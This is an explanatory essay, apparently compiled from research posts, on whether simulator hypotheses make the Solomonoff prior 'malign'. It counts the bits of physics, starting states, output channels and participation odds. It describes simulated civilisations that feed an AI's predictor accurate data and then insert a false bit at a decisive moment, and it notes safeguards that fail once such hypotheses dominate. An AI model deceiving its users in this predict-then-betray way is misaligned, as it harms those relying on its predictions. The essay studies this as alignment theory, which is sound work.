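# The description length of a simulator hypothesis: a simple universe plus an output channel

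## Background: program length as probability, and the two programs to be compared

The universal prior, often called the Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over strings of data that favours strings produced by short computer programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s as an idealised method of induction, which uses everything observed so far to assign a probability to whatever comes next. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data came from, and every extra bit of length halves the hypothesis's weight, so the prior amounts to a numerical version of Occam's razor.

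In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the hypotheses with the most weight would be very odd. Such a hypothesis is a program that runs a simple universe, different from ours, in which living things evolve, work out their own physics and then deliberately write data where a short program would read it. If that data matches our observations, the program competes with ordinary physics as an explanation of what we see. Which of the two gets more weight depends on how many bits each one takes, and nobody has counted them exactly.

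### A machine fed with coin flips

Program lengths are meaningful only relative to a particular universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Such a machine is usually described as having three kinds of tape. It reads the program from an input tape, moving in one direction only. On its work tapes it moves back and forth, reading and rewriting. It writes to an output tape one bit at a time and never goes back to erase or read what it wrote, so nothing on the work tapes can depend on what the output tape holds. This restriction matters when a program simulates a universe, because the universe and everyone in it are patterns on the work tapes, and its inhabitants therefore cannot observe the output.

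Now fill the input tape with fair coin flips. The chance that the flips start with one particular program of L bits is $2^{-L}$. The prior probability of a string x is the total chance of all the programs that make the machine print something beginning with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-L(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine and L(p) is the length of program p. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is a prefix of another. Otherwise the sum would count the same flips twice. In an example from Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), we predict the bit after 0101 by computing the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and dividing each by their sum.

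In this set-up, the code is random, and fixed rules determine the history from the code. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* emphasizes the difference between random code and a random history. If coin flips generated the history directly, the past would carry no information about the future, and sceptics about induction would be right. Random code produces orderly histories far more often than random typing would, because an orderly history has a short code. The post also proves that this procedure is equivalent to first drawing a set of (possibly probabilistic) laws, with simpler sets more likely, and then drawing a history from those laws. A universe with simple physics is therefore an ordinary hypothesis here.

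The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this dependence on the machine as one of two well-known problems with the framework; the other is that no algorithm can compute the prior. The standard reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other once it has read a suitable interpreter. Switching machines therefore lengthens a program by at most the length of that interpreter, and predictions made with different machines converge as data accumulate. This reply is less reassuring here than it would be with unlimited data, because an interpreter may be hundreds of bits long and Christiano's argument can depend on a difference of a few dozen.

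### From lengths to odds

Suppose programs A and B both reproduce the observed data exactly. Before any data arrive, their weights are $2^{-L_A}$ and $2^{-L_B}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to the data, which is 1 for both. The odds of A against B are therefore

$$2^{\,L_B - L_A}$$

and only the difference in length matters. If A is shorter by 10 bits, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1. At 20 bits they are about a million to 1, and at 30 about a billion to 1. To see what this does to a prediction, take A at 200 bits and B at 203, let A print 1 next and B print 0, and ignore every other program. The odds are 8 to 1, so the predictor expects a 1 with probability 8/9.

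The odds stay at 8 to 1 as long as both programs fit the data, even if a camera records for a century. When the programs predict different values for a bit, the observed value eliminates one of them.

The rule extends to programs that involve chance. A program can go on reading coin flips from the input tape and use them as noise, and if it then produces the observed data with probability q, its effective length is L plus $\log_2(1/q)$. Probability and length are the same currency. Christiano leans on this heavily: if only one civilisation in a thousand would adopt some strange policy, a hypothesis that needs the policy pays 10 bits for it, and does not have to spell the policy out. The conversion also works in a hypothesis's favour. A thousand programs of equal length that all print the same data weigh as much together as a single program 10 bits shorter. (Some authors weight a hypothesis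 by its shortest program alone, and *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* shows that this is not quite the same prior as the one that adds up all the codes.)

The formula depends on a program's length but not on how long it runs, which conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is simple. A loop that repeats 10^100 times can have a shorter program than a loop that repeats some patternless hundred-digit number of times, because the patternless number takes about 330 bits to write down. Xu considers programs that predict what a certain person will type. One could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning, and then look up what the person types. The third requires far more computation, but Xu thinks it may well be the shortest, since the starting state of the universe is much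 simpler than the state of a planet or a room. The instructions for finding the person within the universe add some length back.

The fourth entry on his list is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and to read the typing from their simulation.

### The camera and the simple universe

In Christiano's example, someone in 2020 builds an AI, collects the bits from its camera, conditions the universal prior on them, and uses the predictions to make decisions with a lot of money at stake. The explanation this person has in mind, called the intended hypothesis, is a program that runs our physics from its starting state and reads off that camera's data.

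A simulated universe is an enormous evolving state, but the output tape holds a single line of bits. Every program of this type therefore contains a reading rule in addition to the physics. The rule specifies where in the universe to look, when to look and how to decode what is there. The part of the universe that the rule reads is the output channel. In the intended hypothesis, the reading rule is called the bridge rule because it links physics to one sensor's data.

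The bridge rule is the long part of the program because the laws of physics do not refer to cameras. The camera sits on one planet among a great many, moves through space with it, and stores its picture in a form that makes sense only to someone who knows how the hardware works. The program has to specify all of this in terms of whatever the basic ingredients of physics turn out to be. Christiano expects the result to be far more compact than anything existing compression methods could achieve on the footage, but still long enough that a rival program could be shorter.

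He proposes the simulator hypothesis as the rival. This program runs a different, simple universe and reads off what its inhabitants write in order to match our data. The universe might be a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that all update by one fixed local rule. The reading rule might sample one particular cell at a fixed interval and copy its value to the output. On paper, the program consists only of short physical laws, a starting state and a reading rule that suits that universe.

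Everything else happens while the program runs, and running time does not add to its length. Life appears and spreads. After a very long time, some of the inhabitants, the simulators, understand their own physics completely and notice that it can be written as a short program for a certain machine. They conclude that events in their universe contribute to the universal prior on that machine, and that the most influential events are those a short reading rule would pick up. They also work out where, in other universes, somebody bases important decisions on that prior. They reconstruct the data such a person would have seen, write it into the most likely output channels, and continue it correctly. At some moment that matters to them, they write a false bit. By then the predictor may assign most of its probability to their program, in which case it predicts the false bit.

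Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then turns needs no more instructions than one which only predicts correctly, because the turn is a decision the simulators make for their own reasons, not something written into the code. Under the odds rule, the turn still adds one bit if half of all such civilisations would make it, and about ten bits if one in a thousand would. Picking out our camera from all the data streams the simulators could imitate also adds bits.

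### How a detour can be shorter

It still seems perverse that the shortest description of a camera's data should involve an alien civilisation. Xu's analogy is a made-up programming language, python^10. It works like Python, except that it deletes any letter or digit outside quotation marks that doesn't appear ten times in a row. A command to print a greeting, which begins with the five letters of "print" in Python, begins with fifty letters in python^10.

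Python also has a command, "exec", that runs text in quotation marks as a program. In python^10 the command itself takes forty letters, but the text inside the quotation marks is exempt from the repetition, so it can be plain Python. A program with n letters and digits outside quotation marks needs 10n characters for them when written directly. With "exec" it needs n, plus a fixed 44 for the command with its brackets and quotation marks. For the greeting, where n = 5, using "exec" saves one character. At n = 1,000 it takes 1,044 characters instead of 10,000. Nearly every program worth writing in python^10 is therefore shortest as a plain Python program run through "exec", and if the designers of python^10 had built in some safety feature that Python lacks, those shortest programs would bypass it. Without "exec" the same thing would happen with a larger fixed number of extra characters, since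 a programmer could write an interpreter for a better language and continue in that.

In Christiano's argument, the simple universe plays the role of "exec". Describing it adds a fixed length to the program, but the simulators locate the camera data themselves, so the program doesn't need a long bridge rule. The analogy shows that such a detour can work, but makes it look more likely to work than it is. In python^10, the saving grows without limit as the program gets longer, so the fixed length soon becomes negligible. The simulators can save at most the length of the bridge rule, which is finite, so the detour shortens the program only if their universe adds less length than they save.

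### A dispute about constants

In 2016, Christiano claimed that hypotheses containing simulators probably make up the largest part of the universal prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses the prior to make an important decision. Later writers call such a prior "malign".

The uncomputability that Neth mentions leads to an objection to the whole story. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that simulators in a computable universe cannot calculate the universal prior, and neither can anyone they simulate. At most, they can find people using a practical substitute. Such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation before it prints anything would be extremely slow. A reader replies in the comments that simulators can influence a predictor without running a copy of it, much as an expert on a panel can guess what will sway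 a government without replicating that government. I doubt the objection proves that no simulators would try, but it is a fair reason to think that fewer would, and each halving of the fraction that try adds a bit to the simulators' side of the count.

The reassuring theorems about the universal prior do not settle the matter either. If the intended hypothesis has L bits and fits the data exactly, then M(x) is at least $2^{-L}$ for the true data, however long they run. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability the predictor gave it. Total surprise on the true data therefore cannot exceed L bits, so false predictions must eventually stop. But giving the truth a chance of one in a million uses up only 20 bits. If L were 500, to pick a number for illustration, the theorem would allow 25 mistakes of that size. Theorists normally treat L as a constant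 and ignore its size, which is the subject here.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reached a similar position after first rejecting the argument. He reduced it to whether the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits to describe than a pointer to our particular planet and predictor. He could not tell which was longer, but he argued that the pointer could not be much longer, because physics that fills a universe with intelligent life makes intelligence describable in few bits, and intelligence helps to pick out our planet. He guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

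## Listing the costs on each side, and striking out what both sides pay

Wyeth's comparison of one universe's physics with one pointer summarizes a longer one. Both hypotheses include laws, a starting state and a reading rule. The simulator hypothesis has two additional terms, one for the simulators taking part at all and one for their choosing our data as the data to imitate.

| Entry | Intended hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis | Left after subtraction |
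|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Our laws | The laws of some simple universe | The difference |
| Starting state, given the physics | Ours | Theirs | The difference |
| Reading rule, given both | The bridge rule for one camera | A rule for a channel the simulators can write to | The difference |
| Participation | Nothing | $\log_2(1/p)$, if a fraction p of such civilisations act | All of it |
| Target | Nothing extra, because the bridge rule already picks out the camera | The choice of our data among all the streams worth imitating | All of it |
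| Which signal counts as 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Nothing |
| Unpredictable noise | 1 bit per random bit | 1 bit per random bit | Nothing, if both predict equally well |

### Dai's three terms

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on these questions, put the first three entries into a formula, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes:

$$K(P) + K(\mathrm{ICs}\mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}\mid \ldots)$$

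K(P) is the description length of the laws of physics P. The vertical bar means "given", so K(ICs | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces the initial conditions when it already has the laws. For example, the description "all cells blank except one" can be this short only because the laws already define the universe as a grid of cells. Ptr is the pointer, Dai's word for the part that specifies where to look. His three dots stand for everything already described. A program that has the laws and the starting state can compute the whole history, so the pointer can refer to things in that history, such as the first object of a certain kind, and doesn't have to rely on coordinates alone.

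Dai imagines two deterministic universes with the same laws and different starting states. Wyeth's names for them are Predictoria, where somebody uses the universal prior, and Adversaria, where a civilisation has colonised everything and runs a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria with hidden machinery for interfering. K(P) appears on both sides and drops out. What remains is

$$\big[K(\mathrm{ICs}_P\mid P)-K(\mathrm{ICs}_A\mid P)\big]+\big[K(\mathrm{Ptr}_P\mid\ldots)-K(\mathrm{Ptr}_{Sim}\mid\ldots)\big]$$

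where P and A mark the two universes and Sim marks one reconstruction. Dai expects the total to be close to zero. Adversaria's technology is intricate, but it develops by itself when the laws act on the starting state, so no part of the program has to describe it.

Christiano's case differs in that the simulators' universe has laws of its own, and K(P) no longer cancels exactly. Dai's formula also has no separate entry for participation, which he discusses in a parenthesis, or for the target, which sits inside the pointer to the right reconstruction. Written out in full, with primes for the simulators' universe, B for the bridge rule, R for the simulators' reading rule and T for the target, the two lengths are

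$$L_{int}=K(P)+K(I\mid P)+K(B\mid P,I)$$

$$L_{sim}=K(P')+K(I'\mid P')+K(R\mid P',I')+\log_2(1/p)+T$$

and the odds in favour of the simulators are $2^{L_{int}-L_{sim}}$. Both programs also need a few instructions to join their parts together (run the laws, apply the rule, print the result). Those instructions are nearly the same in each.

### What both sides pay

An early critic objected that a program containing deceivers must specify the capacity to plan a deception, which seems to require a long description. Christiano answered in 2018 that the program specifies only a universe that can support life and let it spread. The intended hypothesis must also describe a universe that supports life, since ours contains the person with the camera, so he left the length of that description out of the comparison. The critic agreed that this removed much of the extra length.

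Both universes must support life, so that requirement cancels, but the rest of their description lengths may differ. The intended hypothesis must describe our physics in particular, while the simulators can live in any universe that produces them, including the simplest. But their universe has to meet demands that ours need not. Wyeth lists some of these, including that life has to appear fairly early and that the civilisation needs a great deal of spare computing power. He adds that the intelligence has to evolve. If the program has to spell out what intelligence is, it could use the same code to find the predictor in our universe directly, and going through the simulators would not shorten the description.

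The second item to strike out is the convention for 0 and 1. Suppose a camera's memory stores each bit as a direction of magnetisation. The bridge rule has to specify which direction means 1. A rule with the opposite convention is just as short, but it prints the exact negative of the data, so the first observation rules it out. The simulators face the same arbitrary choice, perhaps between two frequencies of light, and half of the possible rules will invert their message. Each side therefore loses one bit. Simulators can still have influence without knowing which signal means 0. They are trying to reproduce a long string, and a rule that inverts their signal prints a string that matches nobody's data, so the surviving rules are the ones that decode the signal as they intended.

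Noise is the entry most likely to cancel only in part. If a camera adds a thousand fair random bits to its footage, even a perfect theory of the camera gives those bits a probability of $2^{-1000}$. The simulators can do no better, so 1,000 bits come off each side. But they do worse if their model of the camera is slightly wrong. If it gives each true bit a probability 0.1% lower than real physics would, they lose about 0.0014 bits per observation, which is negligible in a short recording but adds up to roughly 1,400 bits over a million observations. This loss grows with the data, whereas every other entry in the table is fixed, so the simulators need a practically exact model of our world. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* grants that if the predictions depend on precise historical detail, the simulation takes much more computation to run. The prior doesn't penalize running time, but the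 simulators have other uses for their computers, so the extra computation makes p smaller.

To see which of the remaining differences matters most, a reviewer of Xu's post imagines an inductive method whose hypotheses need no bridge rules. Only the laws of physics are then left to explain, and the simulators explain no more about them than the true hypothesis does. The reviewer thinks hypotheses with simulators would still exist under such a method but would lose their enormous advantage in length.

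### Why behaviour has a price in bits

Suppose 128 universes have programs of length L that differ only in seven bits of the starting state, and the inhabitants of exactly one universe decide to write our data. That universe's program has weight $2^{-L}$. All 128 together have weight $2^{-(L-7)}$, as much as a single program of L − 7 bits. We can therefore calculate the hypothesis's description length correctly in two ways. The first specifies the exact starting state, which takes L bits, and adds nothing for behaviour because the inhabitants of that universe do act. The second describes the family in L − 7 bits and adds 7 more because only one member in 128 acts. In general, the second method adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the fraction of the family whose inhabitants act. It is the only practical method, because nobody can say which starting states lead to which decisions.

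Christiano illustrates this penalty by imagining our own descendants as the simulators. They could decide at random, with a 1% chance of investing in the project and a 99% chance of ignoring it. This would cut their expected investment a hundredfold and add $\log_2 100$, or about 7 bits, to the description length of the simulator hypothesis. He doubts that they would bother to reduce their investment even that much.

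This looked like a trick to the critic. A buyer who thinks $100 is too much for a pair of shoes can buy them with a probability of 1%, for an expected price of $1, but will then get the shoes only 1% of the time. Christiano's answer is that influence over a prediction isn't proportional to weight. If the simulators start out 1,000 times as probable as the intended hypothesis, they have 99.9% of the probability. If they participate half as often, they still have 99.8%, and even at 1% participation they have 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. They can participate this rarely and keep most of their influence only because their lead is so large. If they started at 8 to 1, 1% participation would leave them with about 7%.

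By the same arithmetic, if the simulators' program is X bits shorter before counting any bits for behaviour, the intended hypothesis is shorter overall only if fewer than one civilisation in $2^X$ takes part. For X = 40, that is fewer than one in a trillion.

Whether p is anywhere near 1% is a separate question. Taking part requires several decisions, and p has to cover all of them together. Four steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the steps before, add about 13 bits. The critic's deeper objection is that sensible agents would refuse at step after step, so the argument has to keep adding a few bits for each unreasonable choice, until the simulators' intelligence explains very little. Wyeth suspects that caring much about influence over universes one can never touch may be a philosophical mistake, which would make the behaviour rarer among civilisations that reason well. Dai needs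 the opposite assumption, that civilisations which reach our stage are fairly likely to go on to run such simulations. It is hard to imagine evidence about any of this. The formula only converts a disagreement about p into bits, so estimates of one in a hundred and one in a million differ by about 13 bits.

### Must a deceiver be longer?

Xu discusses an objection under the heading "Malign implies complex". Two predictors get the first N bits right, after which one stays right and the other gives false predictions. The second seems to need everything in the first plus an instruction to switch, so it must be longer, and programs that stay right should always outweigh it.

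A deceiver that someone writes by hand is longer than the intended program, because it adds an instruction such as "from bit N onwards, print the opposite". That instruction has to contain N. If N is a patternless number around a billion, it takes about 30 bits, so the prior odds against the deceiver are about a billion to one.

As Xu replies, the simulators' program contains no instruction to lie, because the inhabitants decide for themselves to lie. Removing their dishonesty therefore would not give a shorter, honest program. The correct comparison is with the intended hypothesis, which is honest but must include the bridge rule in its description.

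The remaining objection concerns the bits needed to describe the simulators' behaviour, which includes when they lie as well as their decision to lie. Wyeth notes that a complete theory of a simulated Predictoria has to specify the moment of interference. If all the simulators would choose to corrupt the same decision, this adds no bits. If they spread their interference evenly over a thousand decisions, only a thousandth of their weight lies on each, so specifying interference at any one of them adds about 10 bits. Wyeth expects these moments to become rarer, because important moments have short descriptions and there are fewer than $2^n$ descriptions shorter than n bits. A predictor that has passed through many of them without interference should gradually conclude that nobody is going to interfere, though he concedes that this could take many years.

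### Errors in the adding

The easiest mistake is to count an item twice. Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument partly because Adversaria, too, has to specify our planet. It does, but the simulators find the planet by searching only among places where somebody makes decisions that matter to them. The target entry T already covers the bits needed to make that choice, so adding the length of the bridge rule would count the camera twice. If T is the number of bits needed to specify one exact string of data, it also includes the random bits in the string, so noise should not be added separately. Participation can be counted twice as well, when the reading rule is clever. Christiano points out that a program could scan many universes for some structure that hardly ever exists unless a civilisation built it as a signal. Such a rule selects the participants by itself, which removes most of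 the $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for participation.

The published figures use different units. Xu puts a cellular automaton, a starting pattern and a sampling rule at about 16 bytes, whereas Christiano speaks of a few tens of bits. Xu's figure is the larger one, since 16 bytes are 128 bits. Reading it as 16 bits would overstate the hypothesis's weight by a factor of $2^{112}$.

Xu compares his estimate with the observations that the predictor would have collected, which he puts at a million bytes or more, and concludes that there is ample room for a universe with simulators in it, though he admits that this part of his reasoning may run in the wrong order. But the size of the data can't decide between the hypotheses, because if the observations contain a million bytes that no program can compress, the intended program must supply them too, and they cancel. The remaining difference decides, and it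 can be quite small. In the discussion under Xu's post, one participant considers safeguards that stop an AI from acting while hypotheses with a reasonable share of the probability disagree. These fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so for these to work, the intended hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of the malign ones.

The last error is to compare only the shortest program on each side. Dai counts the other programs too when he argues that a trillion reconstructions more than make up for the civilisations that never build any. A trillion programs of equal length together weigh about as much as one program 40 bits shorter, but this adds weight only if each is as short as the single program they replace. If a civilisation runs one simulation, a 20-bit pointer might be enough to pick out the only one there is. If it runs a trillion, naming a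 particular one takes about 40 bits more, and a trillion programs with 60-bit pointers weigh about as much as one with a 20-bit pointer. Wyeth tells a commenter that running a trillion simulations certainly does not multiply the weight by a trillion. Copies do help when the reading rule would otherwise have to hit one arbitrary spot in a large universe, because they give it more spots to hit.

The weight of the intended hypothesis is also a sum over bridge rules. The same footage passes through the sensor, a memory chip, a disk and perhaps later an archive, and a separate bridge rule could read it at each place. If a thousand such rules were equally short, the intended side would gain about 10 bits.

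## Pricing the universe: short laws and a starting state that produces life

The simulators' program starts with the laws of their universe and a starting state. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates the length of both, using Conway's Game of Life as the universe, and the calculation is short enough to check item by item.

code.golf's *Game of Life*, a task on a site where programmers compete to write the shortest code, states the laws in four lines. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive at the next step, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. All other cells are dead at the next step.

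### Xu's sum

Xu lists 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes as possible lengths for a program that runs these laws, depending on the language, and uses the shortest. The friend who wrote the 96-byte version told him that the 6-byte program contains closer to 4 bytes of information. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 by 8 box, at one bit per cell, and at most 2 bytes for sampling one cell at intervals.

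By addition that makes 14 bytes, or 112 bits. Xu gives "maybe 16", which is what the sum comes to if the program counts at its full 6 bytes, so he may have switched between the two figures or simply rounded up. Two bytes hardly matter in an estimate this rough, although they do change the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 65,536. The choice of language matters far more:

| Program for the laws | Total with 10 bytes for pattern and sampling | In bits |
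|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 14 bytes | 112 |
| 32 bytes | 42 bytes | 336 |
| 39 bytes | 49 bytes | 392 |
| 96 bytes | 106 bytes | 848 |

A reader commented on the post that the link for the 6-byte program led to one that seemed to be 32 bytes long. All four totals fall within Xu's range for a universe with simulators, which is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

He also calls Life a reasonable lower bound, which seems backwards. If Life can produce intelligence, its length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest universe that does, because a shorter one may exist. If Life can't produce intelligence, its length doesn't give us a bound.

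### Who supplies the grid?

The same laws can take 6 bytes or 96 because languages differ in how much they have built in. If a language already has the grid and the neighbour counts, a single number can specify the rest of Life, and LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* gives that number as 6152. A rule of this kind specifies whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives for each count from 0 to 8 live neighbours, which makes 18 cases, or 18 bits at one bit per case. In Life the answer is yes in three cases, and 6152 is the sum of their place values, $2^3 + 2^{11} + 2^{12}$. Xu's 4 bytes are 32 bits, which leaves only 14 bits for the grid, the neighbourhood and the instruction to repeat, and that can be enough only in a language that already contains most of these things.

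Some existing languages can express Life briefly. *ALPACA*, a language for defining cellular automata, does so in two short rules, one for dead cells and one for live ones. abrudz's *Stencil* is a code golf language that thinly wraps a single operator of Dyalog APL. McDonnell's *Life* reviews APL functions for the game from the early 1970s onwards and finds that newer operators make it easier to express. Each of these operators shortens the program for Life by adding something to the language.

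With less help, the programs are longer. A player's best entry in code.golf's *Game of Life in GolfScript in Bytes* has 71 bytes, and one in code.golf's *Game of Life in Ruby in Chars* has 79. Akesson's *Brainfuck* presents a version in a minimalistic language that takes many lines, although it includes a user interface. None of these lengths is exactly the description length of a universe. The code.golf task, for example, asks for one step on a 32 by 32 grid, so its programs use bytes to read and print the grid, and omit endless repetition and unlimited space.

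Xu takes the minimum because simulators can concentrate on predictors whose machines happen to give their universe a short description. The inhabitants of Life may well do this, but the person with the camera has one particular machine. If that machine lacks a neighbourhood operator, the program for Life has to include the code for one. Xu guesses that only between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, so the 4-byte figure is wrong for all the rest.

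A better procedure is to fix the machine and find the shortest program on it for any universe that grows intelligent life. Xu comes close to this when he describes his argument as an existence claim, which needs just one simple universe with interested inhabitants. On some machines, the universe with the shortest program may look nothing like a grid of cells. That program may also be longer than the one for Life in its most favourable language, since translating between formalisms can change description lengths a lot, according to *Lambda Calculus Prior*. The intended hypothesis also has to run on the same machine. If an operator for neighbourhoods shortens the program for our own physics, which is local too, that cancels some of the simulators' gain when the two lengths are compared.

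### Sixty-four cells

The estimate of 8 bytes for the starting pattern rests on much weaker evidence than the length of the laws. Xu, who says he is no expert, gives two reference points. A pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever, and a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life.

Growth and copying need only a short description, though this wasn't obvious at first. Gardner (1970) reported that most starting patterns settle into stable figures or oscillate for ever, and that Conway originally conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit. But a growing pattern can be completely monotonous. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* shows a "glider gun", which sends out one small travelling pattern after another. In a variant that *Golfing the Game of Life (and its variations)* describes, a vertical line grows into a fractal of nested triangles. Evolution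 needs copies that vary, pass on their variations and compete, and neither of Xu's examples shows anything like that.

An 8 by 8 box has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion. If exactly one of them leads to intelligence, specifying it takes the full 64 bits. If one in a million does, 20 bits are enough, by the same rule used for the fraction of willing civilisations. If none does, the box has to be larger, and the number of bits grows with its area, to 256 for a 16 by 16 box and 1,024 for a 32 by 32 box. Xu's guess could therefore be too high or too low.

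### Random starts

The program can leave the right pattern to chance instead of containing it. Suppose it fills a large board with coin flips from the input tape. Each possible board then has a tiny weight, but together the boards have the same weight as the short program that draws them. Requiring a board on which the simulators' civilisation arises adds only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to the description length, where q is the share of boards on which it does. A short formula that produces random-looking cells would also work.

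A commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* suggests a random board with $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ cells on each side, and presumes that an AI would turn up somewhere on it. That is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion, cells per side, so the board has roughly $2^{86}$ places where a pattern could sit. A given pattern of n cells appears at a given place with probability $2^{-n}$, so we should expect the board to contain any particular 9 by 9 pattern, but probably not a particular 10 by 10 one. If the smallest seed of life has thousands of cells, the board is far too small for us to expect one.

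Enlarging the board barely lengthens the program, though. A board with $2^{100{,}000}$ cells on each side is large enough for a particular pattern of about 200,000 cells to turn up by chance, and the program can write that side length as a power of two in a few dozen bits. The prior depends on the number of bits needed to specify the board's size, not on the memory or time needed to run it. A random start therefore looks safer than Xu's 64 cells, because the length of its description barely depends on how complicated the seed has to be.

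The weakness of a random board is that debris surrounds any seed and will keep running into it. Another comment in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* says that nobody knows whether robust structures can exist in Life, even very large and slow ones. Its writer speculates that they can, but adds that much simpler patterns might also expand robustly, in which case they would overwhelm anything as large and slow as an intelligent agent. A random board also lacks the landmark that a lone pattern on an empty grid provides, so the output channel may need a longer description.

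### Small machines

Christiano's estimate in 2016 did not depend on Life. He expected that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably implement rich universes hospitable to life. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape, and a table fixes what it does next. With s states and k symbols, the table has sk entries, and each entry picks a symbol to write, one of two directions and a next state. Writing out the table takes

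$$sk\,\log_2(2sk)$$

bits, if we leave aside instructions for halting.

Christiano gives the number of states but not the number of symbols, and the length depends on both. With two symbols, his range of states gives a length of 12 to 32 bits, about the same as Xu's figure for the laws of Life. A machine with separate input, work and output tapes would need a somewhat larger table.

Mathematicians have long competed to build the smallest universal machine. According to Brady, in *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life*, Turing's original machine had 28 states and 15 symbols. A full table of that size would take about 4,000 bits. Later machines are much smaller. A 1962 machine by Marvin Minsky, cited in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), has 7 states and 4 symbols. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) cites two of the other machines below.

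| Single-tape machine | Entries | Bits for the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 symbols (low end of Christiano's range) | 4 | 12 |
| 4 states, 2 symbols (high end) | 8 | 32 |
| 5 states, 4 symbols, universal | 20 | 106 |
| 3 states, 9 symbols, universal | 27 | 155 |
| 7 states, 4 symbols, universal | 28 | 163 |

Cellular automata can be smaller still. Rule 110 is a single row of cells, each on or off, that update according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so the rule takes 8 bits in a language that already describes the row. Matthew Cook proved it universal in 2004. *Some Considerations on Universality* (2009) cites a later proof by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods that Rule 110 is P-complete, which means roughly that predicting it is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time.

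The laws are this short partly because some of the information has moved into the starting state. Cook's construction needs an endlessly repeating background on both sides of the program, where a standard Turing machine has blank tape. Machines that need such a background are called weakly universal. A simulator hypothesis that used one would have short laws but a longer description of the starting state.

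### From computing anything to growing something

These proofs support the claim that very short laws can produce unlimited complexity, but they don't show that life evolves. A universality proof shows that for every computation, some starting state carries it out, and that starting state contains the program. The Game of Life is universal in this sense, and according to Wikipedia it can also simulate a universal constructor, a machine that builds other patterns from instructions. So if any computable universe produces intelligence, some starting state in Life does too, because that universe can be encoded on the grid and run there. But the program then has to describe Life, the encoding and the other universe. This is the "exec" trick again, and it saves nothing unless the other universe already has a short description.

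The simulators need a short or random starting state from which replicators appear and keep evolving. A universe that can run any program might still be a hopeless place for organisms. Rule 110, for example, can run any program, but its structures all lie on a line, so any two moving towards each other must collide.

Ours is the only universe we know produces intelligent life. The simulators could live in a universe with our laws and starting state, or with our laws and a different start, as in Dai's comparison. The shortest description of a universe that produces simulators is therefore no longer than the description of ours, provided that a universe like ours can produce simulators with enough computing power. This limit doesn't depend on any guess about cellular automata. If the Game of Life turns out not to produce intelligent life, the simulators may lose an advantage in the description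 length of their laws and starting state, but they won't be at a disadvantage. Xu's and Christiano's numbers are estimates of how large the advantage might be.

### Wyeth's demands

Wyeth's conditions on Adversaria include the proviso about computing power, computational simplicity, and intelligent life that evolves without being hard-coded.

Hard-coding intelligence would defeat the purpose. Suppose a specification of intelligence takes 1,000 bits. A program could include it and place a ready-made mind in some simple universe. But the intended hypothesis could include the same 1,000 bits in its bridge rule and use them to pick out the inhabited planets in our universe. The 1,000 bits cancel, so the simulators lose most of their advantage in finding the right planet, while their program still needs extra bits to describe a second universe.

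Wyeth's argument assumes that code for making a mind also helps to recognise one. This is true of an abstract definition of intelligence, but less clearly true of a blueprint, because a list of cells that assembles a mind in Life might not help much in finding minds made of atoms. Even so, the blueprint would be long, and the simulators' program would have to include all of it, so hard-coding is a poor choice in either case.

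The same reasoning applies to the starting pattern, since a large designed pattern is a form of hard-coding. Sixty-four bits are too few to encode the design of a mind, but a pattern with hundreds of thousands of chosen cells might encode much of it. A random board avoids this problem because the program doesn't specify the seed.

Ample computation depends partly on size. A 32 by 32 grid has $2^{1024}$ possible states and must eventually repeat itself, so the grid has to be unlimited or at least enormous, which adds few bits to the description. The computation must also be accessible, which is a harder condition to meet. The simulators have to build machines that keep working long enough to reproduce our world, and if debris destroys every large structure in Life, the unlimited grid doesn't help them. How much computation they need also depends on our own universe. Wyeth requires it to be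 computable and preferably simple, because otherwise the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it.

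## Pricing the output channel: where to read, when to start and how to decode

Even a civilisation with all the computing power it needs can affect the universal prior only if the program prints something the civilisation controls. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* allows 2 bytes, or 16 bits, for sampling a cell in the Game of Life. Those bits have to specify where to read, at which ticks (updates of the grid) to read, and how to decode what is there, and most of the difficulty is in specifying the ticks.

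### Place and decoding

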